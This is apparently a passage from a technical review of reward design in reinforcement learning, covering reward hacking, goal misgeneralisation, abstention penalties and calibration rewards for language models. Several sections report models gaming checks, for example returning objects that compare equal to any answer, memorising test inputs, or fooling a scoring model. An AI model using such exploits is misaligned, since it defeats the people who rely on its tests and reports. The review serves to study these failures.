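Larger networks sometimes increased the true reward. In another version of Riverraid, the proxy rewarded the agent for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the game score. Larger networks flew better and scored more. Whether the insulin result counts as a failure depends on the choice of true reward. Larger networks lowered the patient's health risk but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues counted this as a failure because they took the true reward to be the patient's expected costs, but a designer who cared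 mainly about health would not.

A sudden drop is hard to predict from smaller networks. Pan and colleagues tried to detect problem policies by comparing their actions with those of a trusted policy. They reported results for three detectors on five tasks, and each detector performed close to chance on at least one task.

### Does greater capability still widen the gap?

Recent experiments with language models give conflicting answers. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained models to write programs and rewarded them for passing an incomplete set of tests. An incorrect program could pass these tests, for example by returning an object that compares as equal to any correct answer. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer harmless questions about images and refuse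 dangerous ones. Their simplest reward checked only the form of the response and strongly favoured refusing.

| Model size, in billions of parameters | Hacking rate in programming | Hacking rate with images |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 (programming), 2 (images) | 8% | 42.6% |
| 4 | Not tested | 33.2% |
| 7 (programming), 8 (images) | 48% | 19.1% |
| 14 | 65% | Not tested |
| 32 | Not reported | 18.3% |

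The rates measure different things, so only the trends are comparable. The trends are probably opposite partly because the exploits take different amounts of skill. Fooling a test requires some knowledge of programming, whereas any model can refuse to answer. Larger models may also be better at answering the image questions properly. Even so, in 54.9% of comparisons, the much larger model that Yao and colleagues used as a judge rated the largest image model's response worse than its response from before reinforcement learning.

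In the programming experiment, performance also rose and then collapsed. The 14-billion-parameter model's pass rate on the full tests peaked at 49% about halfway through training and then fell to 12%, while its pass rate on the incomplete tests climbed to 86%. When Beigi and colleagues switched a model that had begun hacking to the full tests, its hacking rate dropped from 40% to 3%. After they switched it back to the incomplete tests, hacking became frequent again within 22 training steps, compared with 164 the first time.

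In other experiments, model size made less difference. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, trained models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters in text versions of older grid worlds. In one, the proxy reward includes a penalty for taking a short cut only when a supervisor is present, while the hidden true reward always includes it. In its better runs, the 14-billion-parameter model had a true reward of roughly 25, compared with 10 for the 7-billion one. Its proxy reward was also 15 higher, at about 40 compared with 25, so the gap between proxy and true reward stayed at 15. In a boat race, both models learned to go back and forth over one rewarded square, and their true reward ended near zero.

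Çağatan and Zhao attribute this to the models' initial competence. A model that can already interpret the grid finds the nearest reward at once, and training reinforces collecting it, so the model never takes the safe route. They also tried an algorithm that assigned credit to individual steps, but it couldn't reinforce a route the model hadn't taken.

In *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026), agents wrote 30 large programs, such as databases and compilers. They could see tests of individual features, but not the tests that checked whether those features worked together. Every model could pass nearly all the visible tests, but weaker models did much worse than stronger ones on the hidden tests. Zhao and colleagues call the gap between visible and hidden results reward hacking, although it also includes unintentional failures to build a working program. Stronger models may therefore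 have smaller gaps partly because they are better at programming. Other cases were clearly deliberate exploits, such as a "compiler" that was really a 2,900-line table of memorised test inputs.

How often an agent succeeds honestly also affects whether it hacks. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) studied models that had started solving tasks properly and then went back to hacking. When the tasks were easier, one of two models never returned to hacking, but the other, which solved fewer of them, still did. The researchers then limited how many correct attempts could count towards each training update. The lower the limit, the sooner both models returned to hacking. This could help explain why capability has mixed effects, since a more capable agent is better at finding exploits but also earns more reward without them.

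Reinforcement learning can have a larger effect on reward hacking than some differences in model size. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compares the language model DeepSeek-V3 with R1-Zero, a version given further reinforcement learning. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) reports exploit rates of 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3 and 13.9% for R1-Zero. It does not infer a general effect of scale from comparisons between unrelated models, which also differ in training and prompts. In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, Rogero (2026) finds mixed evidence on whether more capable models hack more often, but concludes that their hacks are more sophisticated. Pan and colleagues' result therefore shows what can happen with larger models, but it does not apply to all of them.

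### The gaps that dense and sparse rewards open

*AI Finds A Way* (2026) distinguishes flaws in the reward from flaws in the environment, such as a bug that lets the agent bypass the task. Designers usually fix reward flaws by changing the reward and environment flaws by changing the environment, though the distinction isn't always clear. The form of the reward affects which flaws the agent can exploit.

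A dense reward gives the agent more terms to exploit. Such terms caused the loops and the waiting near the goal described in earlier sections. Potential-based shaping avoids these problems under the right conditions.

The same problem appears when the extra terms describe the quality of an answer. In Yao and colleagues' experiment, comparing answers with a reference reduced the smallest model's hacking rate from 42.6% to 25.5%. When they added a bonus for citing evidence from the image, which a program awarded by looking for keywords, the rate rose to 27.7%, and on ambiguous questions it rose from 30.6% to 36.7%. In a separate task with charts, hacking fell when a model judged the meaning of the evidence. More detailed rewards can therefore help, provided the agent can't easily satisfy the new terms without improving its answers.

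Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied rewards made up of many criteria. Each medical or scientific question had its own list, and a language model checked which criteria the answer met. With a weak checker, three stronger models judged 39% of newly earned credits in medicine to be wrong at the start of training and 65% by the end. The increase was about the same for models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. About a third of all the wrong credits were given to answers that met only one of a criterion's two requirements.

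With a stronger checker, the share of credits given wrongly in medicine stayed between 15% and 21%. But the list still left things out. Judges who used the list preferred the model's answers from after training, while judges who assessed overall quality without it preferred the answers from before training. The answers had become more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant.

A sparse reward has fewer terms to exploit, but, like a goal state, it specifies only the final check. If the only check is that a program passes its tests, the program can do anything the tests don't cover. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) compares this with economists' finding that workers shift effort towards the tasks their employer can measure. It argues that the problem grows as agents gain more tools, because the number of ways to combine them grows faster than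 the number of checks.

The SpecBench results fit this argument. Among the worst tenth of results, the gap between visible and hidden test scores grew by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in program size. But size explained only about a fifth of the variation, and some small programs also had large gaps.

Making a reward sparser doesn't correct what it measures. If the cleaning agent were rewarded only at the end, for a grid with no visible dirt, it could still cover the dirt instead of removing it. Rewarding each delivery would prevent this, but the agent would have to find dirt, pick it up, reach the bin and empty its load before receiving any reward. Osei added the demonstrations because an agent exploring at random was unlikely to complete that sequence.

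## Can an agent trained on a correct reward still learn the wrong goal?

An agent can learn the wrong goal even when its reward is correct. In goal misgeneralisation, the agent stays competent in a new situation but pursues a goal that matched the intended one only during training. Its behaviour there scores badly even on the reward used to train it, unlike the behaviour of an agent that exploits a flawed proxy, which scores well on its training reward.

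Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish goal misgeneralization from a failure of capability, where the agent no longer does anything sensible, like a robot that falls over in an unfamiliar building. If the robot's goal has misgeneralized, it still walks skilfully but goes to the wrong room. They argue that goal misgeneralization may be more dangerous, because the agent can use its skills to bring about very bad outcomes. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, list it among the ways people could lose control of advanced AI even after specifying its goal perfectly.

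### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco and colleagues gave the first experimental demonstrations. The best known uses CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Reaching the coin gave a reward of 10 and ended the episode, and nothing else gave a reward. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, next to a wall.

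The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still avoided the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

An agent that ignores the coin will sometimes hit it by accident, so its success rate means little without a baseline. A later study, *CoinRun* (2023), reports that an agent trained on 100,000 levels got the coin in 59.13% of test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. This small difference may only reflect the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

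"Run to the end" could mean moving right or moving to the wall. To find out which, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. All 114 times the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right. The training algorithm also trains a critic, which estimates how much reward will follow from each situation. The critic's estimates were highest when the agent was just in front of the wall, and the presence of a coin made no clear difference. The critic and the part that chooses actions had therefore learned different substitutes for the coin.

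### Why the training reward can't settle the question

Suppose the designer wants the agent to go to a lamp, which is in cell 5 of the corridor in every training episode. The designer's reward is 1 for entering the cell with the lamp. A reward of 1 for entering cell 5 would give the same number for every move the agent makes during training.

If we train one agent on each reward, with the same starting parameters and the same random choices, every update will be the same, so the two agents will end up identical. We then start both in cell 2 and move the lamp to cell 0. The best policy is now to go left under the lamp reward, for a return of 0.9, but right under the cell reward, for a return of 0.81. Identical agents follow the same policy, so at least one of them must fail to follow the best policy for the reward it was trained on. More training in the original episodes doesn't help, because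 those episodes contain no information about which reward the designer meant.

The designer can't add that information by multiplying the reward by 10, adding a penalty for each step, or adding potential-based shaping. The distance to the lamp is always the same as the distance to cell 5, so the two rewards still agree after any of these changes. Changing the reward's form might affect which goal the agent learns, but it gives the agent no evidence of which goal is right.

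Langosco and colleagues compare this to a problem in inverse reinforcement learning, where an algorithm tries to infer a reward from observed behaviour. Some rewards, such as a reward and a scaled copy of it, are impossible to tell apart in any situation. Others differ only in situations not covered by the observed behaviour. The lamp and cell rewards are the second kind, so new situations can distinguish them.

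In the corridor, moving the lamp in some training episodes would be enough to distinguish the lamp reward from a reward for entering cell 5. If the agent entered cell 5 while the lamp was elsewhere, it would get no reward, which could happen only under the lamp reward.

The designer can also change what the agent observes. An agent that sees the direction of the lamp but not its own cell number can't learn the wrong goal "go to cell 5". It could still learn another wrong goal, "always move right", because that would still fit every training episode.

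### How much variety is enough?

Langosco and colleagues found that CoinRun agents went for the coin much more often when it was in a random place in just 2% of training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and varied the coin's position only within the last 20% of the level. The agent then generalised to coins anywhere in the level.

Langosco and colleagues trained a simulated mouse to find cheese in a maze. The cheese was always in the top right corner, and the mouse went there even after they moved the cheese. When they instead placed the cheese at random within a region around that corner during training, the mouse kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

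The *CoinRun* study also tested a second agent, which continued to learn in the test levels but received no information about rewards there. This agent went back for the coin in a situation where the standard agent stayed stuck. The new levels showed that the coin could be somewhere other than the end of the level, but not which of the two earned the reward, so the agent's preference for the coin must have come partly from the design of the algorithm.

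### Which goal the agent learns

When several goals fit the training, which one the agent learns depends on what its network and algorithm learn most easily. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so it had learned to follow colour more than shape.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found the opposite tendency, with shape usually mattering more than colour. They trained agents to find an object with a particular colour and shape in a maze, with a reward of 1 for reaching it and −0.1 for every other move. They then tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects, including colours and shapes it had never seen. Both studies used networks designed for images, so a designer can't assume that such networks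 will always favour the same feature.

The agents' choices were fairly consistent, although nothing in training had required this. For each agent, Brown and Young used some of the agent's choices to give every object a score. In 89.7% of the remaining pairs, these scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often.

Earlier training also mattered. Some agents first learned to find one object and then another. After the second stage, they were still attracted to features of the first object, even those the second object lacked. Two agents with the same final task and reward can therefore behave differently in a new maze. But Brown and Young trained each agent only once, and a model that ignored the order of the stages predicted the agents' choices almost as well as their full model.

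### Choosing training levels by regret

A designer can move the lamp if they know about it, but they may not know which coincidence an agent has learned to rely on. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) studied a way to find the useful training levels automatically.

Regret is the best possible return in a level minus the return the agent gets. Suppose the corridor agent always starts in cell 2 and walks to cell 5. When the lamp is in cell 5, the agent gets the best possible return, so its regret is 0. When the lamp is in cell 0, the agent's return is 0 and the best possible return is 0.9, so its regret is 0.9.

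Standard training maximises the average return. If the lamp is in cell 0 in one episode out of 1,000, ignoring it lowers the average by only 0.0009, and training may stop before correcting such a small loss. Minimax regret training instead aims to minimise the agent's worst regret. An adversary, a program that selects levels, searches for those with high regret and gives them to the agent more often. The adversary needs no information about which wrong goal the agent has learned.

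Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that an agent can nearly maximise its average return and still have the wrong goal if the levels that distinguish that goal from the intended one are rare enough. They also proved that an agent that nearly achieves minimax regret will do nearly as well as possible on any mixture of the available levels. The second result assumes that the agent can observe everything relevant about the level and that the adversary can find the levels with the most regret.

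Their experiments used three tasks in 13 × 13 mazes. In "cheese on a dish", a mouse got a reward of 1 for reaching the cheese, and the episode ended when it reached either the cheese or the dish. In most training levels the cheese was on the dish, so going to the dish worked just as well. The researchers also made the dish easier to learn about by giving the network the dish's position six times and the cheese's position once.

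They varied how often a training level separated the two goals, from 1 in 100,000 levels to 1 in 10, and also tried none and all. They then tested the agents on a set of levels, nearly all of which separated the goals. The last column of the table shows roughly how common these levels had to be in training for the standard method, which picks levels at random, to produce the right behaviour.

| Task | Usual training level | Level that separates the goals | Share needed by standard training |
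|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Cheese in the top left corner | Cheese elsewhere | 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Cheese and dish together | Cheese and dish apart | 1% |
| Keys and chests | 3 keys and 10 chests | 10 keys and 3 chests | 10% |

In the third task, the mouse needed a key to open each chest and got a reward only for opening chests. Collecting every key was a good strategy when keys were scarce but wasted time when they were plentiful.

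The researchers compared standard training with two regret-based methods. Prioritised level replay keeps a store of 4,096 levels, adds new ones with high regret, and trains the agent on levels from the store. ACCEL also makes random changes to stored levels, such as adding a wall or moving the mouse's starting point. In the main experiments, these changes never turned an ordinary level into one that separated the goals.

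To prevent misgeneralisation, both methods usually needed fewer levels that separated the goals than standard training did. For example, with the cheese in the corner, all the regret-based versions succeeded when 1% of levels separated the goals. The strongest version, ACCEL with exact calculations of the best possible return, was highly robust in all three tasks, even when only 1 level in 100,000 separated the goals.

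Longer standard training was only a partial substitute for regret-based methods. In the dish task, it eventually corrected the agent's goal when 1 level in 1,000 separated the cheese from the dish. When such levels were rarer, even 1.5 billion steps of standard training did not make the agent as robust as most regret-based methods did in 200 million.

The mouse's observations also mattered. When the network received the dish's position only once, even standard training was fairly robust with few separating levels. Repeating the position made standard training much more likely to produce the wrong goal, although the reward hadn't changed. The regret-based methods did about equally well in both cases.

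### Where the regret method failed

The strongest results relied on knowing the best possible return, which the researchers could calculate because the mazes were small. A designer usually has to estimate it. The practical version used the highest return the agent had achieved in a level as the estimate, which is too low if the agent has never done well there.

In the keys and chests environment, this made ACCEL with estimated regret do worse than standard training. In levels with many keys and few chests, the agent was unlikely to find and open the chests by chance, so its best past return was low. As a result, the adversary's estimate of how much the agent could improve was too low.

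The adversary also needs a way to reach levels that distinguish the goals. When no training level did so and random changes couldn't create one, the regret-based methods failed too. They succeeded when ACCEL could move the cheese freely or change which objects were scarce. Even some fairly robust agents still failed to get the cheese at certain positions in a maze.

When Abdel Sadek and colleagues had the adversary choose levels where the agent got the lowest return, it filled its store with levels that gave the agent nothing to learn from. With the cheese in the corner, about 80% of the stored levels were impossible to solve in most versions of the experiment. Impossible levels have the lowest possible return but no regret, since no agent could do better.

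The method also assumes that the reward is correct in the unusual levels it finds. If the reward is wrong there, the agent will get more practice at pursuing the wrong goal.

### Do dense and sparse rewards generalise differently?

There is little evidence on whether agents learn different goals from dense and sparse rewards when both are correct. Langosco and colleagues suggest that agents may prefer a substitute goal that gives more frequent feedback than the real one. In their keys-and-chests environment, for example, agents collected keys more often than they opened chests. They didn't make the true reward denser to test this explanation.

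*Exploring Exploration* (2020) hypothesized that agents trained with dense rewards would explore less and so take longer to find another route when their usual path was blocked. The hypothesis, made for an experiment comparing children with reinforcement-learning agents, is about finding a route to a known goal, not learning the wrong goal.

Park and colleagues made the closest comparison, using a sparse reward and a dense one that added potential-based shaping to it. They obtained the following scores in a cross-shaped maze with three goal locations, one of which appeared only in evaluation.

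| Reward | Goal 0 | Goal 1 | Goal 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse only | 64.9 | 57.8 | 57.3 |
| Dense only | 67.3 | 69.5 | 57.5 |

The dense reward was clearly better for one goal and about the same for another. But these scores measure how well agents reached a goal, not what the unsuccessful agents were pursuing, so they can't show whether an agent failed because it learned the wrong goal or because it lacked skill.

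Two other studies found opposite effects of dense rewards. *SA-VLA* (2026) reports that dense rewards led to faster and steadier learning when fine-tuning a robot-control model, including on tests without task-specific practice. In *Driving Beyond Privilege*, Khanzada and Kwon (2025) trained simulated cars to follow lanes and overtake. Agents with a sparse reward for success did better on unfamiliar routes than agents with a dense reward, and their success rate at lane-following was about 23% higher in relative terms.

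The driving study doesn't isolate the effect of reward density. Its dense reward also covered speed, lane position and other factors, so it didn't match the measure of success. The sparse-reward agents also learned to predict their surroundings partly from a model trained with the dense reward, and they did better than sparse-reward agents without this help.

*Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows how the numbers in a reward can carry information about new situations. Its algorithm adjusted the shaping rewards according to how well the trained agents did in a separate set of environments, which supplied the useful information. The resulting agents coped better with unfamiliar mass, friction or gravity. The study tested the agents' skill under new physics, not their choice between two goals.

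A direct test of whether shaping changes the goal an agent learns would be to train two groups of CoinRun agents with the coin always at the end of the level. One group would get a reward only for reaching the coin, and the other would also get potential-based shaping for approaching it. Researchers would then move the coin and compare how often each group went toward it. Shaping might change which goal the agents learned, even though approaching the coin in training would always mean approaching the end of the level too.

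## How does the form of the reward affect language models?

Reinforcement learning treats a language model as a policy. The state is the prompt plus everything the model has written so far, the action is the next token (a word or part of a word), and an episode is one complete answer. For each prompt, the training program samples several answers from the model, scores them, and adjusts the model to make higher-scoring answers more likely.

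Many of the experiments below use an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares each answer with the others in its group. An answer's advantage is

(its reward − the group's average reward) / the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Suppose a model writes four answers to a question and only one is right. If the right answer gets a reward of 1 and the others get 0, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The right answer's advantage is then 1.73, and each wrong answer's is −0.58. Training makes every token of the right answer more likely, including those in any mistaken steps. If all four answers get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

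Multiplying all the rewards by a positive number, or adding a constant to them, doesn't change the advantages, so scoring answers as 1 and −1 has the same effect as scoring them as 1 and 0. The form of the reward starts to matter when there are more than two outcomes, or when the score also depends on how the model reached its answer.

### When does guessing pay?

A model that is unsure of an answer can guess or reply "I don't know". Suppose a right answer gives 1, "I don't know" gives 0 and a wrong answer gives −k. If the model has a probability p of being right, its expected reward for answering is

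p − k(1 − p),

which is above 0 when p is greater than k/(1 + k). More generally, if "I don't know" gives a reward of a, answering pays when p is greater than (a + k)/(1 + k).

| Right | "I don't know" | Wrong | Answering pays when the chance of being right is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | −1 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 0 | −3 | 3/4 |
| 1 | −0.5 | −1 | 1/4 |
| 1 | 0.5 | −1 | 3/4 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | Never |

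Two of these rules are equivalent, because halving the rewards 1, 0 and −3 and adding 0.5 to each gives 1, 0.5 and −1. A designer can therefore discourage guessing equally well with a larger penalty or a reward for abstaining.

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared right-or-wrong scoring with a rule that gives 1, 0 and −1. The models answered factual questions from four sets, using retrieved documents. *KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) made the same comparison on the NaturalQuestions set. The table gives both studies' results for Llama-3.1-8B, as percentages of questions.

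| Training | Wei: right | Wei: abstained | Wei: wrong | Gao: right | Gao: abstained | Gao: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7 | 8.2 | 54.1 | 38.7 | 6.0 | 55.3 |
| Right-or-wrong | 52.2 | 0.1 | 47.7 | 56.3 | 0.0 | 43.7 |
| 1, 0 and −1 | 44.4 | 36.8 | 18.8 | 34.9 | 53.6 | 11.5 |

Right-or-wrong scoring produced the most right answers and almost eliminated abstention, as the threshold of 0 predicts. The penalty removed more than half the wrong answers but also some of the right ones. Abstention was related to difficulty. Wei and colleagues' model abstained on 84.5% of the questions that almost no method could answer.

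Wei and colleagues also tried giving −0.5, 0 and 0.5 for abstaining, which moves the threshold from 1/4 to 1/2 to 3/4. On one of the four sets, abstention rose from 15.4% to 24.0% to 33.7%, and wrong answers fell from 26.9% to 19.4% to 15.8%. They prefer a reward of 0 because it gave the best "truthfulness score", the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones. But that score equals the average reward under this rule, so the comparison favours it. A designer who gives more weight to avoiding errors might choose 0.5.

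### Models that stop answering

A penalty for wrong answers can teach a model to abstain before it has learned what it could answer. Gao and colleagues call this the "abstention trap". Suppose a group contains three wrong answers and one "I don't know". Under the rule of 1, 0 and −1, abstaining has an advantage of 1.73, as high as that of the single right answer in the earlier example. Lowering the reward for abstaining from 0 to −0.99 would leave the advantage at 1.73, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation.

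Early in training, groups with only wrong answers and abstentions were much more common than groups with both abstentions and right answers. Training therefore pushed the model towards abstaining, which left fewer right answers to reinforce. In one setting, Llama soon abstained on every question. All the responses in each group then had the same reward, so learning stopped.

Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, found a similar collapse with a large penalty. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on logic puzzles about characters who either always tell the truth or always lie, using penalties from 0 to 20. Without a penalty, the model solved 84% of the puzzles and almost never abstained. With a penalty of 1, it solved 77.5%, abstained on 19.5%, and gave wrong or badly formatted answers to only about 3%. With a penalty of 10, more than 99% of the answers it gave were right. With a penalty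 of 20, it abstained on every puzzle.

With a penalty of 20, abstaining on everything gives an average reward of 0, while the model trained with a penalty of 10 would have averaged 0.559 under the same scoring. The collapse was therefore a failure to learn a better policy. The model trained with a penalty of 10 nearly collapsed too. It abstained on 97% of the easier puzzles around step 80 of training, but on only 10% by step 300.

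The penalty had a milder effect when Mohamadi and colleagues trained a larger model, Qwen3.5-4B, on school-competition mathematics. A penalty of 1 reduced wrong answers from 11.4% to 6.25%, while right answers fell only from about 88.6% to 87.6%. A penalty of 10 reduced wrong answers to 2.75%, but the model abstained on 34% of the problems.

Gao and colleagues avoided this problem by making the reward for abstaining depend on the rest of the group. If no answer in the group is right, "I don't know" gets 1 and a wrong answer gets −1. If at least one is right, wrong answers and abstentions both get −1. They also used plain right-or-wrong scoring for half of the data in the first stage of training. Llama then answered 42.7% of the questions correctly and 16.7% wrongly, compared with 34.9% and 11.5% under the fixed rule. The new rule partly explains the extra errors, because it no longer rewards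 abstaining more than a wrong guess on questions that the model sometimes gets right.

A reward rule can also work better in practice than its optimal policy suggests. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) gave a reward of 1 for either a right answer or an expression of uncertainty, so a model could get the maximum reward by never answering. Qwen3-8B instead abstained mainly on questions it would have got wrong. A model that already answers a question correctly gains nothing by changing its response, and the paper's explanation is that training changes the model as little as possible.

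### Rewarding accurate confidence

Instead of choosing between answering and abstaining, a model can give an answer along with a confidence between 0 and 1. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, used the reward

c − (q − c)²,

where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence. The squared term is the Brier score, a standard measure of the accuracy of probability forecasts. A right answer with a confidence of 0.9 gets 0.99, and a wrong one with the same confidence gets −0.81.

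If an answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is highest when the model's stated probability q equals p, which gives an expected reward of p². The model therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating that answer's true probability.

Both parts of the reward are necessary. If the model were rewarded only for accurate confidence, it could give an answer it knew to be wrong, state a confidence of 0 and get a perfect score. Replacing the Brier score with another common measure, the logarithmic score, can cause the same problem even when right answers also earn 1. An answer with a 50% chance of being right would then have an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 at best, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence would get 0.

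Damani and colleagues compared their reward with right-or-wrong scoring on Qwen2.5-7B. Calibration error is the average gap between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right.

| Test | Accuracy, right-or-wrong | Accuracy, with Brier score | Calibration error, right-or-wrong | Calibration error, with Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, the training task | 63.0% | 62.1% | 0.37 | 0.03 |
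| Six other question sets | 53.9% | 56.2% | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Mathematics, with separate training | 72.9% | 72.7% | 0.26 | 0.10 |

The new reward greatly improved calibration with little effect on accuracy. On the six other question sets, right-or-wrong training made calibration worse than in the original model, which had a calibration error of 0.40. A designer can also get much of the benefit without changing the reward, by training a second model to predict whether the first one's answers are right. This approach had errors of 0.07 on HotpotQA and 0.24 on the other sets, but it requires running two large models.

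### Scoring the final answer or each step

For a language model, the sparse form of reward is an outcome reward, which is a single score for the whole answer. The dense form is process rewards, which are separate scores for the intermediate steps. *VeriGate* (2026) describes the usual trade-off. An outcome reward is hard to exploit if a reliable program checks the answer, but it doesn't identify which steps helped. Process rewards identify them, but usually come from another trained model, which can make mistakes.

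Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Imitation*, isolated the effect of timing by giving the same total reward in both forms. They first trained a model to imitate example answers and saved a copy halfway through. The reward for each token was

log(probability under the finished model) − log(probability under the halfway copy),

so the model earned more for tokens that it had learned to favour in the second half of training. One version of reinforcement learning used these rewards token by token, and the other added them up and gave the total at the end.

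When the total reward is given at the end, every token gets credit for the whole answer, including the parts written before it. Token-by-token rewards remove this source of noise, because each token gets credit only for itself and what follows.

The next table shows how often a judge, GPT-4o, preferred the resulting model's answers to those of the model trained only by imitation. Each figure is an average over three sets of instructions.

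| Starting model | Total at the end | Token by token | Token by token, without the halfway copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.7% | 61.9% | 47.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 54.8% | 57.4% | 45.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 47.9% | 60.3% | 42.5% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 62.7% | 64.1% | 49.2% |

The token-by-token reward did better with all four models, though only Mistral showed a large difference. The last column shows that a dense reward can also do harm. Without the halfway copy, the reward is just the log of a probability, which is never positive. Each extra token then adds a penalty, so the model gets a higher total reward by writing less, like the corridor agent that leaves early to avoid more penalties.

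The same problem affects rewards for steps of reasoning. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes a reward that gives each step the log of its estimated probability of being correct. Ten steps with a probability of 0.95 each add up to −0.51. If the language model writes the same reasoning as one long step, and the scoring model still gives it 0.95, the total rises to −0.05. Averaging the step probabilities has the opposite weakness, because padding raises the average. Adding four trivial steps with a probability of 1 to a single doubtful step at 0.4 raises the average from 0.4 to 0.88.

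Language models have learned to raise their reward both by adding steps and by cutting them. *ScalePRM* (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a reward that weighted the average step score at 40% and the overall verdict at 60%. The reward and the number of steps both rose steadily during training. Under another reward rule, which had no penalty related to the number of steps, the model reduced its solutions to a single step.

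In *Stop Summation* (2025), one way of comparing answers within a group disadvantaged those with more steps, and the model learned to write one enormous step. In other cases it wrote no real steps. The scoring model read from left to right, so it gave a meaningless opening a high score even though nothing useful followed. Adding a reward for a verifiably correct final answer helped, but training still collapsed at step 365 when the step rewards had double the weight.

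Outcome rewards have the same weakness when a trained scoring model does the checking. In another *ScalePRM* experiment, the language model attempted the given problem and then added a different problem with its solution. The scoring model gave the whole response full marks even though the original attempt was wrong. With two of the scoring models, the reward reached its maximum within 50 to 100 training steps.

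### Bonuses for using tools

A model that can search for information may also receive a bonus for searching well. The designer then has to decide whether to give the bonus when the final answer is wrong.

In *OpenReward*, Hu, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained a model to judge which of two long answers was better by searching Wikipedia and scientific and medical papers. The reward was 1 for a correct judgement, plus a bonus of up to 0.5 for choosing suitable tools. They "gated" the bonus, so the model received it only if its judgement was correct.

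Without the bonus, the model avoided the tools, wrote shorter responses and judged less accurately, a pattern the paper calls "lazy searching". When the bonus no longer depended on a correct judgement, the model searched excessively. Doubling the bonus while still requiring a correct judgement made no statistically significant difference, so in this experiment the requirement mattered more than the size of the bonus.

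*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) compared gated and ungated bonuses for a 4-billion-parameter model that answered questions by searching. The main reward was F1, a score from 0 to 1 for how closely an answer's words match those of the correct answer. The model also got a bonus for basing its answer on the retrieved text, and penalties for extra searches, repeated searches and badly formed commands.

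The ungated version added these terms to F1. The training reward rose to about 0.50 by step 1,000, while the share of exactly correct answers fell from 26.8% at step 500 to 19.9%. Training collapsed at step 1,302. Verma doubled the limit on response length, suspecting it was the cause, but training collapsed again at step 1,416.

The gated version used

F1 + F1 × σ(F1) × (bonus − penalties),

where σ is a smooth function that rises from 0.5 to 0.73 as F1 goes from 0 to 1. The multiplier on the bonus and penalties is 0 for a completely wrong answer, 0.31 for an F1 of 0.5 and 0.73 for a perfect match. A partly correct answer therefore still gets part of the bonus. Verma reports that the gate stopped the reward hacking. However, it also removes the penalties when an answer is completely wrong, so the model loses nothing by searching too much on a question it fails.

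Verma's evidence is less certain than the figures suggest. Verma describes the ungated run as collapsing in one chapter, but as surviving with worse results in a later table. Two evaluations of the best gated model, each with 500 questions per set, gave averages of 30.8% and 23.1%. Verma could not explain the difference, though the model was the best of its family in both.

The two studies also found different results when the reward included no bonus or penalty for searching. Hu and colleagues' model searched too little, while Verma's made many useless searches. The tasks may explain the difference. A judge choosing between two answers can be right half the time without searching, but a model answering an open question often needs to search, and extra searches don't reduce its reward. When the reward covers only the final answer, the amount of searching depends on the task and the model's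 existing habits.

### The same reward with different instructions

A language model also receives a written description of its task, but changing that description after training may have little effect. Mohamadi and colleagues told 11 leading models of 2025 that they could abstain and that a wrong answer carried a penalty of 1, 5, 25 or 100. The models typically abstained on fewer than 1% of questions, even though more than 10% of their answers were wrong. At a penalty of 100, a model that is wrong 10% of the time would score far better by abstaining on every question.

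Damani and colleagues saw a similar limit. When they asked the model trained with right-or-wrong scoring to analyse its uncertainty, its calibration error on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the Brier score had an error of 0.09 even when told to skip the analysis.

Instructions can have a much larger effect when they are present during training. In inoculation prompting, the designer adds an instruction to the training prompts that permits or requests an undesired behaviour, then removes it when people use the model. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) credits the technique to Wichers and colleagues (2025) and Tan and colleagues (2025). The reward can stay the same. If a flawed test rewards cheating, training makes the model more likely to cheat in response to the training prompts. When those prompts ask for cheating, the model may learn to cheat only when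 asked.

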